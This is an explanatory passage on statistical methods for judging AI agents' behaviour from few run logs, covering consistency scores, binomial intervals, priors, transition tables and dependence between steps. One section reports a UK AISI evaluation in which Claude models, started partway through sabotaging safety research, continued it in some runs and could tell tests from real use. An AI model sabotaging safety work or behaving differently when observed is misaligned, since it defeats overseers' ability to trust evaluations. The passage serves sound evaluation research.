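In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) developed scores for how closely an agent's runs resemble each other. They tested 15 models on the 165 GAIA questions and on 26 airline customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature 0 where the provider allowed it. Three of the scores concern behaviour and range from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect agreement.

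The score for the *mix* of actions compares how often each type of action occurs. If *P* and *Q* are the shares of each action type in two runs, and *M* is the average of the two, their Jensen-Shannon divergence is

½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*)

The divergence between two runs is 0 if their shares of each action type are identical and 1 if they have no action type in common. The score is 1 minus the average divergence over all pairs of runs.

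The score for *order* uses the edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one list of actions into the other. The team divides this by the length of the longer list and again subtracts the average from 1. If one run goes search, search, read, edit and another goes search, read, search, edit, the mix is identical and scores 1. Turning one list of four actions into the other takes two edits, so the order scores 0.5.

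The score for *resources* uses the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. The team computes this coefficient for quantities such as cost, time and number of calls across the runs of a task, averages the results, and raises e to the negative of that average.

The group's online dashboard gives results for whole benchmarks in *Benchmark: GAIA* and *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and for single models in pages such as *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The airline range in the table comes from an earlier version with 13 agents.

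| Tasks | Agents | Mix | Order | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 15 agents | 0.71–0.90 | 0.53–0.79 | 0.54–0.77 |
| Airline | 13 agents | 0.82–0.89 | 0.70–0.79 | 0.77–0.85 |
| Airline | GPT-5.2 | 0.857 | 0.754 | 0.811 |
| Airline | GPT-5.5 | 0.883 | 0.815 | 0.840 |

The mix of action types scores higher than their order for every agent. *Key Findings*, the group's summary of the results, calls this the "what but not when" pattern, in which agents reliably choose similar types of action but vary the order.

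The scores support the first half of that claim better than the second. With these formulas the order score can never exceed the mix score, because any difference in the mix also requires edits to the list. Suppose the second run goes search, read, read, edit, with a read in place of one search. The mix then scores 0.94 and the order 0.75, a gap of 0.19, although the agent has replaced an action without reordering any. The gaps on GAIA range from 0.07 to 0.23, so replaced actions alone could produce them. A fairer test would compare the order only between runs with the same mix.

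The order of actions can be consistent between runs when tasks are short. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran each of six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as looking up a contact or scheduling a meeting. The average order score, calculated with the same formula, was 0.87, even though the temperature was 1.0. Most tasks took only two or three tool calls, which left little room for variation. The score was 0.79 on deliberately vague requests, such as help preparing for tomorrow's meetings.

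The arguments that agents passed to their tools agreed less well, with an average score of 0.69. This score is the share of argument values that two runs have in common at the same step. It partly reflects differences in order, since one extra call near the start moves every later call to a different step. Many of the remaining differences were harmless, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another. Agreement in arguments did not predict whether agents completed the task correctly, but agreement in tool order did. Where the order score was at least 0.90, 90% of runs were correct, compared with 61% where it was lower.

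Harmless variation of this kind can change how many events a rule counts. In the six-run example, the rule counts a repeated call only if its arguments exactly match those of the failed call. It does not count a retry that differs only by a capital letter, though most readers of the log would call it a repeat.

How soon the actions in identical runs start to differ depends on the model. Yagubyan found that 60% of first differences occurred in the first two steps, but many of these runs had hardly any later steps. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that require several searches. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 2.3 distinct sequences of actions in ten runs, and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 4.2. Llama's runs first differed at the second step on half of the questions, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude and GPT-5. The four models ranked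 in the same order for consistency on a set of coding tasks. Chance alone would produce this match only one time in 24, so how much an agent varies may be a fairly stable property.

Consistent behaviour does not imply good results. On GAIA, an agent with 26% accuracy had nearly the same consistency scores for mix, order and resources as one with 69% accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest this is because larger models can solve a task in more ways, but they did not test this.

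Effort varies most on open-ended tasks. Converted back to standard deviations, the GAIA resource scores are roughly 26% to 62% of the mean, compared with 16% to 26% for the airline tasks. An estimate of a GAIA question's resource use from one run can therefore easily be off by a quarter to a half. Averaging five runs reduces the standard error to between 12% and 28% of the mean.

### Tendencies that many runs reveal

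Agents have lasting habits, and the best evidence comes from large collections of logs. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) grouped 345,667 published runs by model, kind of task and harness. It discarded every group with fewer than ten runs and sampled at most 30 runs from each remaining group, which left 27,803 runs by 80 models.

Another language model labelled what the agent was doing at each step, such as planning or evaluating. From these labels and the agent's choice of words, the team computed 318 features. Some were simple frequencies, and others measured how often one kind of step follows another, or whether an activity comes early or late. The team then removed the average effects of task and harness and ran three tests on each feature.

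The team first tested whether each feature was repeatable. For each model and kind of task, they split the runs at random into two halves and checked whether the halves' averages agreed. Only 179 of the 318 features passed, so for many features even an average over several runs was not repeatable. The second test was whether models that score high on one kind of task also tend to score high on others, and 118 features passed both tests. The third required at least 10% of the remaining variance to lie between models, and 79 features passed all three. These include 45% of the features based on wording but only 15% of those based on actions, so models are easier to tell apart by their wording than by their actions.

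The 79 features fall into six clusters. Zhao and colleagues gave the clusters names that sound like character traits, but the names are shorthand for patterns in the logs.

| Trait | Pattern behind a high score | Among the highest | Among the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | States the next move at almost every step | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3 | GPT-5.1, o3 |
| Deliberate | Analyses each result before acting | Kimi K2.7 Code, Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Nano |
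| Talkative | Writes full sentences instead of terse notes | GPT-4o, Llama 3 models | GPT-5 Codex models, MiniMax M2.1 |
| Responsible | Uses "we", "you", "please" and "thanks" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | Qwen3.7 models, Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Energetic | Narrates its own checks, with words like "Great" | DeepSeek V3.2 Exp, GLM 4.6 | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 |
| Absolutist | Uses many words like "never" and "always" | Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 | No clear group |

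The last trait was the least stable when the team left out one kind of task at a time. The models' answers to personality questionnaires had almost no relation to the patterns in their logs, so questionnaires can't replace the logs as a source for these profiles.

The third test also shows how a feature can be a real and lasting property of a model and still be barely detectable in any one log. A feature that only just passes has an intraclass correlation of 0.10, so 90% of the variance across single runs comes from differences between runs of the same model. Averaging *n* independent runs divides that part by *n*, so the share due to differences between models becomes 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/*n*), which is 53% for ten runs and 77% for thirty.

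These runs mostly attempted different problems, so the variation within a model includes differences between problems as well as between identical runs. A trait here is a model's average behaviour over many problems, and the model may behave quite differently on a particular one.

A single log can also differ from a coding agent's usual behaviour. The nilenso blog post *Trajectory shapes* covers 730 tasks, with one run per model on each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran about three checks for every edit, while GPT-5 ran about one check for every three edits. GPT-5 did no checking in about 40% of its runs and at least some in the other 60%. If three of its runs were picked at random, all three would include checking 22% of the time, and none would include it 6% of the time. More than a quarter of such samples would therefore wrongly suggest that GPT-5 always or never checks its work.

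### What a few runs can indicate

On a short task with an obvious procedure, three to five runs usually give a fair idea of which tools the agent uses, and often of their order. The broad mix of actions also repeats fairly well on longer tasks. Wording, exact arguments and the path through an open-ended task vary more, so a few logs can give examples of them but cannot establish what is typical. Five runs are enough to estimate cost and time roughly, but not to detect a 10% difference between two agents.

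These judgements hold only for the task that the agent repeated, not for general habits such as planning before each step.

How often an agent repeats a failed call is harder to estimate from a few runs than its mix of tools, because every action in a log counts towards the mix, but only the actions that follow a failure count towards the rate of repetition. Even if runs B and D in the example each contained fifty actions and had nearly the same mix, each would still have only two failed calls from which to estimate that rate.

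## Counting transitions: what two, ten or a hundred say about a rate

In the six-run example, the agent repeated neither of its two failed calls in run B and both in run D. The intervals below assume the best case, in which the opportunities are independent and share one underlying rate. Opportunities within a run often influence one another, which usually reduces the information in the count, so real intervals tend to be wider.

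### Independent opportunities with one rate

If an agent shows a behaviour with probability *p* at each of *n* independent opportunities, the number of events follows the *binomial distribution*. The probability of exactly *x* events is

C(*n*, *x*) × *p*<sup>*x*</sup> × (1 − *p*)<sup>*n* − *x*</sup>

where C(*n*, *x*) is the number of ways to choose *x* of the *n* opportunities. If the agent repeats failed calls at a rate of 25%, two failed calls bring no repeat with probability 0.75² = 56.25%, one repeat with probability 37.5% and two with probability 6.25%.

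An analyst with a log has the reverse problem of estimating an unknown rate from known counts. One solution is the exact, or Clopper-Pearson, interval, which *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) describes along with alternatives. Its lower limit is the rate at which the chance of seeing *x* or more events is 2.5%, and its upper limit is the rate at which the chance of seeing *x* or fewer is 2.5%. Run D had two repeats out of two, so its lower limit solves *p*² = 0.025, which gives 16%. Its upper limit is 100%, since an agent that always repeats would certainly produce that result.

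| Events / opportunities | Run | Observed rate | 95% exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0/2 | B | 0% | 0% to 84% |
| 1/2 | A | 50% | 1% to 99% |
| 2/2 | D | 100% | 16% to 100% |
| 2/4 | C | 50% | 7% to 93% |
| 3/10 | E | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 12/60 | F | 20% | 11% to 32% |
| 0/10 | – | 0% | 0% to 31% |
| 0/50 | – | 0% | 0% to 7% |
| 50/100 | – | 50% | 40% to 60% |

The intervals for B and D share every rate from 16% to 84%, so both runs could easily have the same underlying rate. Overlap is only a rough guide, since two intervals can overlap slightly even when the data do show a difference, but a direct calculation supports the same conclusion here. If B and D have the same rate and the agent repeated two of their four failed calls, there are six equally likely ways to place the two repeats among the four calls. Two of the six put both repeats in the same run, so a contrast as complete as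 the one between B and D would arise by chance one time in three. Every rate from 16% to 32% lies inside the intervals of all six runs.

### Why the shortest runs look the most extreme

A run with three opportunities can only produce an observed rate of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. If the underlying rate is 50%, the closest possible results are 17 percentage points off.

The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a result favours one rate over another. It is the probability of the result under the first rate divided by its probability under the second. Two events in three opportunities have a probability of 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1% if the rate is 70%, and 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 18.9% if it is 30%, so the result favours 70% by only 2.3 to 1. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely beforehand should still see a three in ten chance that the rate is 30%. Twenty events in thirty opportunities, the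 same observed rate, would favour 70% by about 4,800 to 1.

Short runs also produce most of the extreme rates. If the underlying rate is 25%, a run with two opportunities has a 62.5% chance of showing 0% or 100%. That chance falls to 32% with four opportunities, just under 6% with ten, and about one in 30 million with sixty. The standard deviation of the run rate falls from 31 percentage points with two opportunities to less than 6 with sixty.

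If an analyst sorts runs by their rate, the short ones will therefore tend to collect at both ends of the list, even when the agent behaves the same way in every run. In the example, A, B and D have two failed calls each. At a shared rate of 25%, there is about a one-in-seven chance that at least one of these three runs shows a rate of 0% and at least one other shows 100%. An analyst who reads the logs with the most extreme rates is therefore likely to pick short runs, which provide the least information about the agent's rate.

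### How many opportunities a given precision takes

Setting 1.96 standard errors, the half-width of a 95% interval when data are plentiful, equal to a margin *m* and solving for the number of opportunities gives

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

The number of opportunities needed for a given margin of error depends on the rate, which is not yet known, so planners usually assume the worst case of 50%. A margin of 10 percentage points then requires about 96 opportunities, and a margin of 5 points about 384. If the rate is near 25%, about 72 and 288 are enough. Run F's sixty failed calls give a margin of roughly 10 points on their own, while the other five runs have only twenty failed calls in total.

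These numbers count opportunities for the behaviour, not steps. An agent whose tools fail once in every twenty actions needs almost 2,000 actions to produce 96 failed calls. The formula also uses a margin in percentage points. A margin of 5 points is useless for a behaviour that occurs 1% of the time, so rare behaviour needs a different calculation.

### When the behaviour never appears

If an event occurs at a rate of *p* per opportunity, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent opportunities is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after no events in *n* opportunities, we can be 95% confident that the rate is at most about 3/*n*. This is called the *rule of three*. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits this kind of bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A well-known safety benchmark has 520 harmful prompts,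 and if all 520 answers are harmless, the bound is just under 0.6%.

The rule is a little stricter than the exact intervals above, which allow a 2.5% chance of error on each side. For 0/50, it gives an upper bound of 6%, where the table has 7%. It works poorly below about thirty opportunities. For two, it gives 150%, when the correct one-sided bound is 78%.

UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* tested four Claude models acting as research agents inside an AI company, across 297 distinct scenarios, and found no spontaneous sabotage by any of them. If each model attempted each scenario once, and the scenarios were independent draws from a population with one sabotage rate, the 95% upper bound on each model's rate is 3/297, or about 1%. A model that sabotaged one task in a hundred would have a 5% chance of completing the whole suite without sabotaging any.

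The assumption of independence is doubtful here. In an earlier round of the tests, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026) built every scenario by choosing a setting for each of four factors: the goal of the research, the method, whether the work threatened to replace the model, and whether the model worked alone. Many scenarios therefore shared the same goal or method. If a model's willingness to sabotage depended only on the goal, and the 297 scenarios used thirty goals, the suite would be equivalent to thirty independent trials and the bound would be 10%.

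The count of zero also depends on the grading. Language models flagged suspicious transcripts, and human reviewers attributed the flags to grader errors. Such a review removes false alarms but does not find sabotage that the grader missed. If the grader caught only half of all cases, the bound would double to 2%. Souly and colleagues point out that a sabotage grader is hard to tune without a confirmed case. The institute also reports that all the models, when asked, could reliably tell the scenarios from real use, so even a larger suite may not measure their rate in real use.

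The institute also started the models partway through a sabotage attempt. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 3% of the time. Whether chance could explain this gap depends on the number of runs. With 100 runs per model, the exact intervals would be 3% to 14% and 1% to 9%, which overlap a good deal. With 1,000 per model, they would be about 5% to 9% and 2% to 4%.

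A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a clean result, one with no events, favours one rate over another. Kaur calculates that 138 independent clean trials make a 1% rate half as plausible as before, relative to a rate of 0.5%, and that 458 make it a tenth as plausible. A clean result on the 297 scenarios, if they are independent, would favour 0.5% over 1% by about 4.5 to 1. It would favour 0.05% over 0.1% by less than 1.2 to 1, because a suite of that size would probably produce no events at either rate. Even 100,000 clean trials cannot halve the odds of a rate below roughly 1.4 in 100,000 against a rate half as high. Kaur concludes that benchmarks can support claims about common kinds of harm, but that claims about very rare ones need other evidence.

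### Why the usual formula fails at small counts

Most published error bars for a proportion come from the normal formula, which takes the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors and calculates the standard error from that same rate. When the observed rate is 0% or 100%, the standard error is zero, so for two repeats out of two the formula gives a rate of exactly 100% with no uncertainty. *Bootstrapping*, which draws new samples at random from the data, fails in the same way because every sample drawn from two repeats contains only repeats.

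The *Wilson interval* avoids this by using the scatter that each candidate rate *p* would itself produce. It contains every *p* for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) of *p*. A Bayesian interval comes from using the data to update a *prior*, a distribution that describes which rates seemed plausible beforehand. The last column below uses a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible.

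| Events / opportunities | Normal formula | Exact | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0/2 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 84% | 0% to 66% | 1% to 71% |
| 1/2 | −19% to 119% | 1% to 99% | 9% to 91% | 9% to 91% |
| 2/2 | 100% to 100% | 16% to 100% | 34% to 100% | 29% to 99% |
| 0/10 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 31% | 0% to 28% | 0% to 28% |
| 3/10 | 2% to 58% | 7% to 65% | 11% to 60% | 11% to 61% |
| 12/60 | 10% to 30% | 11% to 32% | 12% to 32% | 12% to 32% |

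The choice of method hardly matters at sixty opportunities, but at two it changes the limits by up to 18 points, even among the three sound methods.

The normal formula can also fail with larger samples. Brown and colleagues computed its *coverage*, the share of repeated experiments in which the interval contains the true rate. For a 95% interval and a true rate of 0.5%, coverage is 94.5% with 591 observations and 79.2% with 592. It drops because, with 592 observations, the interval calculated from a single event ends just below 0.5%, and about 15% of experiments produce exactly one event. At a true rate of 50%, more data can also make the interval less reliable. Coverage is 95.1% with 17 observations and 91.9% with 40.

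The same weakness appears in language-model evaluations at ordinary benchmark sizes. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated 80,000 evaluations with known true accuracies and between 3 and 100 questions. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals from the normal formula contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95% at every size. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of these and consider the exact interval too wide. Brown and colleagues also prefer Wilson or a similar Bayesian interval for samples of 40 or fewer, and call the exact interval "wastefully conservative".

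Evaluators have begun to follow this advice. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a study in which language models design training set-ups for robots, uses ten trials per method and task. Ten trials have only eleven possible results, so the paper lists the Wilson interval for each in a short table. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, use Wilson intervals for agents that operate apps through the screen, and state that coverage stays close to 95% with as few as three runs and with rates near 0% or 100%.

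That last claim is too strong for rare behaviour. With three opportunities and a true rate of 6%, the Wilson interval contains the true rate only 83% of the time, because one event in three, which happens in about one case in six, puts the lower limit just above 6%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports a lowest Wilson coverage of 89% in its own tests, but Brown and colleagues show that coverage can fall to about 84% even in large samples when the true rate is close enough to zero.

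The exact interval's coverage never falls below 95%, which makes it the better choice for checking a claim about one short run, even though it is wider. For run D, the Wilson interval excludes a rate of 30%, yet an agent with that rate would repeat two failed calls out of two 9% of the time, which is hardly rare among a handful of runs. Wilson is the better choice for summarizing many runs, where an interval that is too wide hides real differences.

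### How much a prior contributes

A Bayesian estimate can look more informative than the data because part of its information comes from the prior. The usual priors for a rate work like imaginary observations. A uniform prior adds one event and one non-event, so the estimate after *x* events in *n* opportunities is (*x* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Run D's 100% becomes 75%, and run B's 0% becomes 25%. The prior supplies two of the four observations behind each of these estimates. In run F it supplies two of 62, so the estimate only moves from 20% to 21%.

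Other priors give different estimates. Brown and colleagues recommend the Jeffreys prior, which adds half an event and half a non-event and puts run D at 83%. An analyst who had watched the agent repeat two of eight failed calls on similar tasks might use those eight as the prior, which puts run D at 40%. All three estimates are legitimate, and they differ this much because two observations provide little information about the rate. The choice of prior still makes a noticeable difference at ten opportunities. After 0/10, the 95% interval ends at 28% with the uniform prior and at 22% with the Jeffreys prior.

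When every agent has the same number of attempts, a uniform prior does not affect their ranking, as *Don't Pass@k* (2025) shows for benchmark scores. When the counts differ, the prior can change the ranking. Run B has the lowest observed rate of the six, but its adjusted rate of 25% is higher than run F's 21%. The order of B and F depends on the two imaginary observations the prior adds, so neither ranking is very reliable.

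A Bayesian 95% *credible interval* contains the rate with 95% probability, given the prior and the model. Many people misread an ordinary confidence interval this way. An analyst who wants to state such a probability has to name the prior, and with two opportunities it is worth also showing the result under a second prior.

### Tables of transitions

A rate of repetition is one number, but many studies of agent logs estimate a table that gives, for each kind of behaviour, the probability of every kind that could follow. With eight kinds of behaviour, the table has 8 × 8 = 64 cells. Ten transitions can fill at most ten cells, so at least 54 stay empty, and each row has 1.25 transitions on average.

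The plain estimate divides the count in each cell by the total of its row. *Estimating the Entropy Rate of Finite Markov Chains* (Vegetabile, Molet and colleagues, 2017) applied it to short recordings of rodent mothers caring for their young, to measure how predictable the mothers' behaviour was. On sparse data the plain estimate exaggerates predictability. If a behaviour occurs twice and the same thing follows both times, its row has one cell at 100% and the others at 0%. The relevant sample size is the row total, so a log with hundreds of transitions can still have only two in the row of interest.

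Tables also grow quickly when they include more history. If the next behaviour depends on the previous two, eight kinds of behaviour make 64 possible pairs, each with eight possible successors, so the table needs 512 probabilities. An analyst with a short log must choose between a simple table that may omit relevant history and a detailed one that is nearly empty.

TraceToChain, the method in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, deals with empty cells by *smoothing*. It adds one imaginary transition to every cell, including two extra columns for runs that end in success or in failure at that point. If *c<sub>ij</sub>* is the number of moves from state *i* to state *j*, *c<sub>i</sub>* the total for the row and *m* the number of states, the estimate is

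(*c<sub>ij</sub>* + 1) / (*c<sub>i</sub>* + *m* + 2)

Suppose there are six states, and the logs show the agent leaving one of them twice, both times for the same next state. The estimate for that move is (2 + 1)/(2 + 6 + 2) = 3/10, or 30%. Each of the seven other outcomes gets 10%, though none of them happened. A reader who saw only the finished table would think the agent's behaviour varied a great deal, even though it made the same move both times.

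The cause is again the weight of the prior. Smoothing extends the uniform prior from two outcomes to eight, so the row now combines eight imaginary transitions with two real ones. The 95% credible interval for the move is 7% to 60%. Nothing in the data rules out rates above 60%, and the exact interval for two out of two is 16% to 100%. The estimate also depends on how many states the analyst divides behaviour into. With three states instead of six, the same two transitions would give 3/7, or 43%.

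Smoothing matters less as data accumulate. If the agent made the same move ten times out of ten, the estimate with six states would be 61%, and with 100 out of 100 it would be 94%. In a table with eight states and two exits, smoothing adds 80 imaginary transitions to ten real ones, so the result comes almost entirely from the prior. Smoothing adds no evidence about the agent, but it is still useful because a zero in the table would make some sequences of behaviour impossible and distort any prediction based on them.

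*Measuring the Unmeasurable* gives an interval for every cell of the transition matrix, so readers can see which rows have few observed transitions. On logs modelled on seven agent systems, the median interval for a transition probability was about 11 percentage points wide, and the widest in each set was between 24 and 34 points. In a separate test, the method was fitted to 200 runs and predicted how often 200 new runs would have succeeded by each step, with an error of at most 5.3 points. Those runs were synthetic and came from a process that satisfied the method's assumptions, so the test shows that the estimation works when the assumptions hold, but not whether they hold for real agents.

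### Longer patterns need far more runs

Deng (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Genome*, built such a table from 347 runs of one agent system in real use over eight days. Each of the 3,015 steps is labelled as exploring, executing, planning or verifying. Four labels make only 16 cells, and 3,015 steps is far more than most analysts have for a single agent.

Even so, the rates in some rows are estimated much more precisely than in others. Execution led directly to verification in 2.1% of the roughly 1,000 transitions in its row, which gives a 95% interval of about 1% to 3%. Verification was rare, and the published percentages for its row correspond to just 87 transitions. Planning, the most common successor, followed verification 40% of the time, with a 95% interval of 30% to 51%.

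Deng estimates how many runs are needed to study longer patterns reliably, where "reliably" could mean, for example, seeing each pattern at least 20 times.

| Steps in the pattern | Possible patterns | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | about 300 |
| 3 | 64 | about 1,500 |
| 4 | 256 | about 5,000 |
| 5 | 1,024 | about 50,000 |

These runs averaged 8.7 steps, so agents that work longer would produce more patterns per run. The estimates are also optimistic for rare patterns. Verification directly after exploration made up 0.2% of the moves out of exploration, or two or three occurrences in the 347 runs, so 300 runs would yield far fewer than 20 occurrences.

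Small counts also limit what Deng can conclude about success. All twenty runs in which verification directly followed an execution step succeeded, and Deng's system cites this result when it urges the agent to verify its work, saying that such steps "correlate with 100% success rate". But 92.5% of all the runs succeeded, and at that rate twenty runs would all succeed 21% of the time. The exact interval for 20/20 is 83% to 100%, which includes the overall rate. Deng notes that the samples are small. Verification may well help, but these twenty runs are only weak evidence that it does.

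Deng examined every pair and triple of steps and found that one triple, plan-explore-plan, was associated with significantly lower success (83.3% in the 42 runs that contained it). At the 5% threshold, on average one in twenty patterns with no effect will appear significant by chance, so this finding needs confirmation on new runs.

Deng switched off one of the system's rules after seeing more data. The rule stopped long sequences, which were treated as a warning sign after the first 92 runs. In the full set of 347, runs of more than 15 steps succeeded 97.4% of the time, better than the average.

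## Checking whether the transitions in one run count as separate evidence

Run F supplies sixty of the eighty failed calls in the six-run example, and its Wilson interval of 12% to 32% is by far the narrowest. That interval assumes the agent's decisions after each failed call were independent. But the agent made all sixty decisions in one run, with one growing context, so they may resemble each other, for two reasons.

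*Serial dependence* means that what happens at one opportunity affects the next. An agent that has just repeated a failed call may be stuck in a loop, which makes it more likely to repeat the next one. A *run-level difference* shifts the rate for the whole run, perhaps because of an early plan, a broken server or a misread instruction. A longer run can make up for serial dependence, but not for a run-level difference.

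### When each step resembles the one before

The simplest model of serial dependence is a two-state chain, in which the probability of an event depends only on whether the previous opportunity produced one. The *lag-one correlation*, ρ, is the probability of an event after an event minus the probability after a non-event. Suppose an agent repeats 62.5% of failed calls that come right after a repeat and 12.5% of the others. Its overall repeat rate is then 25%, and ρ is 0.5. The correlation falls quickly with distance, to 0.25 between opportunities two apart and 0.03 between those five apart.

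The *effective sample size* is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the dependent ones. For a long run with *n* opportunities, it is approximately

*n* × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size is a third of the count, so sixty failed calls give about as much evidence as twenty independent ones. The true standard error is then 1.7 times the one from the usual formula. It still shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer, because the effective sample size keeps growing, reaching 200 at 600 calls.

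An analyst can check a single log for serial dependence if it is long enough. Suppose that in run F another repeat came directly after seven of the twelve repeats, but a repeat came after only five of the 47 other calls that had a successor. The two rates are 58% and 11%, so ρ is about 0.48 and the sixty calls carry as much information as about 21 independent ones. Run C has only three pairs of successive failed calls, far too few for this calculation. Pooling the pairs from all six runs gives more data but can mislead. If the runs have different rates, repeats will tend to follow repeats because both come mostly from the runs with high rates, even if the calls within each run are independent.

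### When something shifts the whole run

Now suppose that each run has its own rate, and that opportunities within the run are independent at that rate. The intraclass correlation *r*, here with runs as the groups, measures how much the runs differ. The *design effect* is the factor by which this similarity multiplies the variance of an estimated rate. For a run with *m* opportunities it is

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

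and the effective sample size is *m* divided by the design effect. With *r* = 0.1, run F's design effect is 1 + 59 × 0.1 = 6.9, so its sixty calls are worth 8.7 independent ones. As *m* grows, the effective sample size approaches 1/*r*, which is 10.

| Opportunities in one run | Worth with serial dependence (ρ = 0.5) | Worth with run-level differences (*r* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 | 6.9 |
| 60 | 20 | 8.7 |
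| 600 | 200 | 9.9 |
| 6,000 | 2,000 | 10.0 |

The limit exists because a very long run gives a nearly exact estimate of that run's rate, but that rate is only one draw from the rates the agent could have had. If the overall rate is 25%, *r* = 0.1 means that the rates of individual runs have a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. Even 6,000 failed calls in one run would therefore leave an uncertainty of 14 points in the estimate of the agent's overall rate, the same as ten independent calls. For run F, replacing the 60 failed calls with their effective sample size of 8.7 widens the Wilson interval from 12%–32% to about 5%–53%.

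A single log gives no estimate of *r*. If a misread instruction raises the rate throughout a run, the log looks like one from an agent whose rate is usually that high. Only other runs of the same task can show that the rate was unusual. The value of 0.1 used here is an assumption, and *r* could be larger or smaller for a particular agent and behaviour.

### What logs of real agents show

*Taxi* (Dar, 2026), a report on a system for analysing agent logs, contains the clearest measurement of serial dependence in a large set of them. Four agents, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, examined 2,737 warnings from automated code checkers and decided whether each pointed to a real security flaw. They had the same tools and at most 20 steps per run. Dar sorted the 87,140 steps from 10,515 runs into 29 kinds of behaviour, such as tracing data through the code or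 recovering from an error.

On runs held back for testing, knowing the current behaviour reduced the uncertainty about the next one from about 4.2 bits to 3.3, which is like narrowing the choice from 18 equally likely options to ten. Successive behaviours are therefore clearly dependent. Also knowing the behaviour before the current one removed at most another 0.02 bits, so it adds almost nothing to the prediction.

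These figures are averages over all behaviours and can't be converted into a ρ for a single behaviour. Some behaviours cluster more than others. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, tended to follow one step of error recovery with another, so its reactions to successive errors probably carry less information than the same number of independent reactions would. Almost none of the agents retried an identical call after a failure, so the 25% in the invented example would be high for them.

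We can't tell from Dar's data how much runs of the same task differ, because there is only about one run for each combination of agent and warning. Four agents and 2,737 warnings make 10,948 combinations, slightly more than the number of runs. If an agent behaves unusually on one warning, we can't tell whether the cause was the warning or that particular run. The 0.02 bits don't rule out lasting differences between runs, because an earlier step would carry very little information about them. For a yes-or-no behaviour, *r* = 0.1 would add less than 0.01 bits, but it would make a run of any length worth at most ten independent observations.

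The task affects the mix of behaviours in a run. Dar compared how often each behaviour occurred in pairs of runs, on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. Pairs in which different models worked on the same warning averaged 0.58, and pairs in which one model worked on different warnings averaged 0.29. The steps of a run therefore share the influence of its task, as well as anything peculiar to the run, so they are not fully independent evidence of how an agent behaves across tasks.

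Some dependence has features of both simple models. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes *self-conditioning*, in which a model's past errors in its context make further errors more likely. Performance improved significantly when the researchers showed the model only its most recent turns, though this works only on tasks that don't need the older ones. Asking the model to check its own work did not fully remove the effect. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which summarizes the same experiments, self-conditioning did not depend on model size and disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. Where it does occur, a chance error at step 3 can raise the error rate for the rest of the run, so what starts as serial dependence has the effect of a run-level difference. The early divergences that Bjarnason and colleagues traced, where a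 few different words led to a different strategy, can have the same effect.

Dependence also arises when several agents share a run. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) put eight copies of one model into each simulation, where they discussed a budget for 30 rounds. A personality questionnaire before and after measured how much their answers on unrelated matters had changed. The researchers averaged the eight agents' results to get one number per simulation. In one scenario, all eight simulations with discussion showed more change than any of the five without. That is the most extreme of the 1,287 ways to divide thirteen simulations into groups of eight and five, which gives *p* = 0.0008, so analysing whole runs can produce strong evidence even when there are only thirteen of them.

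Zheng and colleagues estimated intraclass correlations between −0.079 and 0.129 for agents in the same simulation. Negative values easily arise by chance with so few simulations. At the upper end, the design effect is 1.91, so eight agents provide about as much information as four independent ones. The paper recommends counting each simulation as one replicate however many agents it contains. This is the right unit for a significance test, but the other seven agents still add information because they make the simulation's average more precise.

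### The same mistake in other sciences

Ecologists have argued about this problem since the 1980s. Hurlbert's *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (1984) introduced the term *pseudoreplication* for testing a treatment's effect when the treatment was not repeated or the repeats were not independent. Hurlbert found it in 27% of 176 published experiments, and in 48% of those that used statistical tests. R. A. Fisher, who founded much of modern experimental design, made the same mistake in 1923 when he tested the effect of manure on potatoes in a field with manure on only one half.

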